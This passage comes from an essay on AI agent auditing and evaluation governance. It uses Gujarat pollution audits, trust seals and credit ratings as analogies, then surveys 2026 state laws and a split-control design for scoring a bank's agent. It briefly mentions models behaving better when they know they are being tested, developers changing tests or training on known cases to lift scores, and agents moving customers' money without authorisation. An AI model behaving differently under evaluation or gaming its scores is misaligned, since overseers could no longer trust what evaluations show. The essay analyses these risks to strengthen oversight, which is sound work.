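- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors, as measured by the colleges' readings, received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

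The colleges also rechecked a sample of the control plants, which still hired their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to fall just below the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
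| Plants with assigned auditors | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform lowered this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since the assigned auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The difference therefore did not come from using better auditors. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it more honestly when their income no longer depended on the plant.

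Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below the control group's about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty control plants account for part of this gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator punishes large violations most harshly, and it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so the worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate report. An accurate score for an AI agent may change little unless customers or a regulator will act on it.

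Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time. The parts probably depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional rechecks.

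The old system already had safeguards similar to those in recent AI laws. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet control plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Likewise, a bank offered an AI audit with AAL-2 access for $50,000, when the estimated cost is $1 million or more, should ask which parts of the work the auditor would leave out.

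The experiment did not solve two problems that also affect AI. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, much as a model may behave better in a test. Roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit. An AI audit may also be harder to recheck, because two pollution readings are more likely to match than two graders' judgements of whether an agent misled a customer.

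### Trust seals and credit ratings

Audits were compulsory in Gujarat, but when certification is voluntary, the worst firms may be the keenest to get it. Benjamin Edelman studied this in 2011 using website seals, which certify that a site meets certain standards, for instance on privacy. He found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had much more to gain from a seal than sites that visitors already trusted, and the checks were too weak to keep the dubious ones out.

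An example with invented numbers shows how much a certificate's value depends on the checks behind it. Suppose 10% of AI agents are dangerous, and suppliers apply for certificates for 60% of the dangerous agents and 30% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous share of certified agents | Dangerous share of uncertified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant passes | 18% | 6% |
| The certifier rejects 80% of dangerous applicants and no safe ones | 4% | 12% |

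In the first row, the bank would do better to choose an agent without a certificate. It therefore needs to know how many applicants fail, a figure certifiers seldom advertise.

Credit ratings provide evidence on what happens when the rated party pays. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies that issued the debt, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in method could also explain this, but earlier ratings also suggest that who pays matters. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did while only Moody's charged issuers, and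 that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched.

Having users pay for a rating has its own weakness, because one buyer can pass the rating on to others for free. If 200 banks want the same $1 million audit of a developer, each would rather let another bank pay for it. They could split the cost equally and pay only $5,000 each, but someone would have to organise it.

Incentives can also differ among staff in the same organisation. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of one rating agency in which the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. A bank that scores its own agent should therefore keep the grading away from managers whose bonuses depend on launching the agent.

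### Six candidates

The table shows what each candidate would contribute to the pipeline. It groups the choice of measure with the choice of inputs, and grading with aggregation.

| Who is in control | Measure and inputs | Record | Grade and aggregate | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model's weaknesses and can avoid testing them | Has the model's outputs, but may not see what happened in the bank's systems | Has the most expertise, and wants a good score | Can withhold bad results |
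| Operator or platform | Knows its own rules and customers | Has the log of executed actions | Can check real outcomes, but knows less about the model | Wants to keep customers |
| Auditor paid by the developer | Negotiates them with the developer | Depends on what the developer hands over | Has outside expertise, and wants to be hired again | May need the developer's consent |
| Auditor paid from a pool | Follows the pool's rules | Needs a right of access as well as funding | Has no client to please, but could skip work | Can follow a fixed schedule |
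| Government body | Can set them by law, and may favour national security | Can have legal power to demand records | Has security expertise and limited staff | May keep findings secret |
| Competing scorers | Make different choices, which can expose gaps | Often have only ordinary users' access | Make different errors, unless they share a grader | Are hard to silence |

Giving the developer control is the cheapest option and the best for privacy, because the conversations stay where they are. But a developer that controls all six steps can improve its score by changing the test. Even a harness chosen in good faith can change how the models rank, as happened with the simulated bank. Outsiders will still usually need the developer to supply records and explain them.

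The bank can better see whether a transfer reached the right account, and it already holds its customers' data, but customers and regulators would have to trust a score that the bank gave itself. A platform that lists agents from many suppliers could compare them on similar tasks, which no single operator can do. If it earns a commission on each task, however, it loses money by giving a popular agent a low score.

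Hiring an outside auditor adds expertise and some independence. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations currently depend on philanthropy and payments from developers. They note that even assessors who take no payment may hold back, because they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. Paying assessors from a central pool would mean they no longer had to please a client for money, but they would still need access, so the pool's rules would also have to oblige developers to open their records.

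A pool need not be expensive. A levy of 0.2% on a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would raise $1 million, the lower end of the estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Finding suitable auditors may be harder than funding them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so assigning auditors entirely at random could send the wrong experts. The pool could instead choose at random among the auditors qualified for each subject, but if only two qualified, a developer would have an even chance of getting the one it prefers.

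Insurers are another possible source of funding, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think they merit particular attention. But an insurer cares mostly about the losses it covers. If the bank's policy excludes small mistaken fees, the insurer has little reason to pay anyone to count them. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend a payment model yet.

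A government body can demand records without negotiating and doesn't depend on the developer for business. Its staff may also know things about weapons or cyberattacks that private auditors don't. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, though its American counterpart has much less. But customers may object more to a government reading their conversations with a bank than to a private auditor reading them.

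Gujarat provides some evidence that government inspections are not enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a second report on the project, describes a separate trial that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and suggest that penalties came too many steps after an inspection to have much effect. New York's regulator had the opposite problem with hiring audits because it missed most of the potential violations.

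Competition among scorers protects against one scorer's mistakes or secrecy, but it means paying for the same work several times. It can also inflate scores if the developer advertises only the highest one, much like publishing only the best of many tested variants. Reporting the median would avoid this. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required payment up front. Under a similar rule, AI scorers would be paid even if the developer disliked the result, although they might still worry about being hired again.

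Whether scorers make different mistakes matters more than how many scorers there are. Suppose three scorers each miss 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss a given failure 2.8% of the time. If all three use the same AI model and miss the same failures, the majority will still miss 10%, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

### Laws and promises in 2026

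On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, so a bank choosing an agent in December 2026 cannot yet rely on them.

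California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | The developer | Anyone who wants an assessment can hire a designated verifier, but nobody has to |
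| Who pays? | The developer, with no payment dependent on the result | The assessed company may pay, with no payment dependent on the result |
| Who sees the logs? | The auditor, where reasonably necessary for the audit and under the developer's security rules | The law gives verifiers no right to see them |
| Who publishes? | The developer, within 30 days and with redactions | The law does not require anyone to publish findings about a system |

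Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risk, which include publishing a safety framework and complying with it. The law lists the subjects a framework must address, but the developer writes the framework and therefore controls much of what the auditor will measure. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore have a perfect audit even if its agent sent one transfer in a thousand to the wrong account.

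The ban on payments that depend on the result is useful but does not remove the auditor's conflict of interest. Suppose an audit is worth $1 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance that the developer switches auditors next year from 10% to 60%. The report then costs the auditor $500,000 in expected revenue, even though the developer has paid this year's fee in full. Illinois does not require random assignment of auditors or rechecks, both of which were part of the Gujarat reform.

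The law has some strengths that the New York hiring rules lacked. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, and the report must describe the evidence, the methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must explain its redactions as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the full report until five years after the model is withdrawn. But the developer can forbid the auditor to copy or remove material, so an outsider would struggle to regrade the evidence. Morrison Foerster reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for failures such as not publishing a required document. A company with $500 million in revenue might lose less money by paying the lower penalty than by publishing a very bad audit.

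California's SB 813 tries to improve the supply of assessors without requiring anyone to use them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation, then reports each year on its methods and relevant changes to its funding. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, and these must take conflicts of interest and misleading reports into account. If an AI system causes harm, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

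CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill gave developers of certified models a presumption in injury lawsuits that they had taken reasonable care. Removing that presumption makes a certificate less valuable, so fewer developers may get one, but it also gives them less reason to look for a lenient verifier. A later version would have had a state commission develop the assessment standards, but the final law leaves more of that choice to the verifiers. Because participation is voluntary, Edelman's result could recur if the agency designates verifiers that almost never fail anyone.

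CIO Dive reports that AB 1405's registry includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version would also have let the public report auditors' misconduct, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The state agency estimated that running that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. A registry can help a bank find out whether an auditor exists and whether anyone has complained about it. It would also have to include the audit reports to reveal the kind of repetition alleged in the Delve case.

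In the European Union, outside evaluation comes mainly through the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign the code must undergo independent external evaluation unless they can't find qualified assessors. That exception could matter a great deal while the field of assessors is so small. The requirement also applies after a model goes on the market, so the code gives at least some attention to deployed behaviour. Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

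In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The same month, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Before relying on either promise, the bank should ask who chooses the outsiders, who pays them, which logs they can open, and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

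Evaluators who work inside a developer could learn about problems much sooner than an annual auditor, but they might also come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. Rotating evaluators regularly might also help, though new evaluators would need time to learn the company's systems, and rotation did not prevent false reports in Gujarat.

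### Objections to outside control

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A description of how a filter works could help someone evade it, and details of where the model's weights are stored could help someone steal them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or an AI model could summarise them for the rest of the team. Someone would have to check the summaries, because METR found errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of transcripts. Keeping the exact test cases secret from developers can also protect the score, because developers who know them can train for them.

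Users' privacy is a stronger objection, since a customer who tells the bank's agent about a divorce or an illness has not agreed to let an auditor read it. Removing names does not always help, because the details may still identify the person. The scorer can limit the intrusion by reading only a sample. If the agent handles a million tasks a month, a sample of 3,000 exposes 0.3% of them but reveals little about rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tasks, which would expose 30% of the month's total.

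For rare failures, the scorer could send its grading program to the bank and receive only the results. Staff would read only the cases the program flagged, plus a small random sample of the others to estimate how many failures it misses. Because the bank could alter the program or its results, the scorer would have to rerun the program on some of the records itself. This arrangement protects most customers' conversations but makes the work slower and more expensive.

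Outsiders may also misunderstand what they grade. A transfer that looks unauthorised could be a standing order, and a refusal that looks unhelpful could be a legal requirement. The people who run the system should therefore be able to challenge verdicts. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured way to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. One way to do this is to publish both the original and corrected verdicts. If the bank gets 30 of 33 failures overturned, readers can then ask whether the scorer was careless or gave in too easily to the bank's objections.

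The last objection to a common scorer is that many people may rely on the same wrong score. If 100 banks use one scorer and it overlooks a way to make an agent steal money, all of them could approve that agent in the same week. If each bank ran its own tests, their mistakes would probably vary more, but many small banks would test badly or not at all. A better answer is a common scorer that publishes its methods and lets a second organisation regrade a sample using a different model and some human graders.

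### Split control

These objections are much weaker if no single organisation controls the whole pipeline. Under split control, the developer or operator supplies the records, and another body chooses which ones to examine and grades them. For the bank's agent, split control could work as follows.

1. Measure. The scorer, the bank and its regulator agree on a definition of failure in advance, for example an executed transfer that the customer did not authorise. The scorer has the final word.
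2. Inputs. The agent's real tasks are the inputs. The bank numbers every task when it starts, and the scorer draws a random sample after the tasks are finished.
3. Record. The bank keeps the records. Before the scorer draws its sample, the bank sends it a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the record.
4. Grade. The scorer compares the sampled conversations with the payments that the bank's systems made. A second body regrades 20% of the sample.
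5. Aggregate. The scorer calculates the failure rate by a published formula, separately for each version of the agent.
6. Publish. The result comes out on a fixed date, with the number of tasks and missing records. The bank can add a reply but cannot stop publication.

Drawing the sample afterwards prevents the bank from preparing the chosen cases. The sample has to be random for the same reason the live checks on approved changes do.

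The rule for missing records also matters. Suppose the scorer asks for 3,000 records, the bank cannot find 30 of them, and the other 2,970 contain three failures. The failure rate in the sample could be from 0.1%, if none of the missing tasks failed, to 1.1%, if all of them did. If the scorer ignored the missing records, the bank would benefit from losing its worst cases. Publishing both figures gives the bank a reason to keep complete records.

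The bank could also leave a task off the list, and the fingerprints would not help. To detect this, the scorer needs a second source, such as other banks that received transfers from the agent's customers. If the bank had omitted 5% of the agent's transfers, there would be a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) that 100 transfers drawn at random from the other banks' records would all be on the first bank's list. This check works for payments but not for bad advice, which leaves no record at another bank.

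Fingerprints also cannot show that a record was true when the agent wrote it, so the scorer still needs the payment system's separate log. The developer would have to supply one more record, showing which version of the model handled each task.

The second body guards against a lenient scorer by regrading a random sample of tasks. If the scorer hides ten failures, a 20% sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a 5% sample has about a 40% chance. The second body will catch a sampled failure only if it grades that task correctly.

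An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would need a small change so that it counts every disagreement. The researchers there averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the colleges', so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low. A scorer that wrongly passed ten bad transfers and wrongly failed ten good ones would look perfect on such an average. The bonus should also give more weight to missed failures if they do customers more harm. A third person should decide disputed cases, because otherwise the scorer could earn its bonus by learning to copy the second grader's mistakes.

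Splitting control doesn't settle who hires the scorer. If the bank can replace the scorer every year, the scorer has much the same incentive as the auditors hired by Gujarat's plants. The bank's regulator could collect a fee from every bank that uses such agents and assign the scorers itself. Without such a scheme, a small bank could join with others to hire one scorer for several years, under a contract that no single bank could end because of a bad result, such as a finding that its agent had moved customers' money without permission. This would be weaker than assignment by a regulator, since the banks might all prefer a flattering score.
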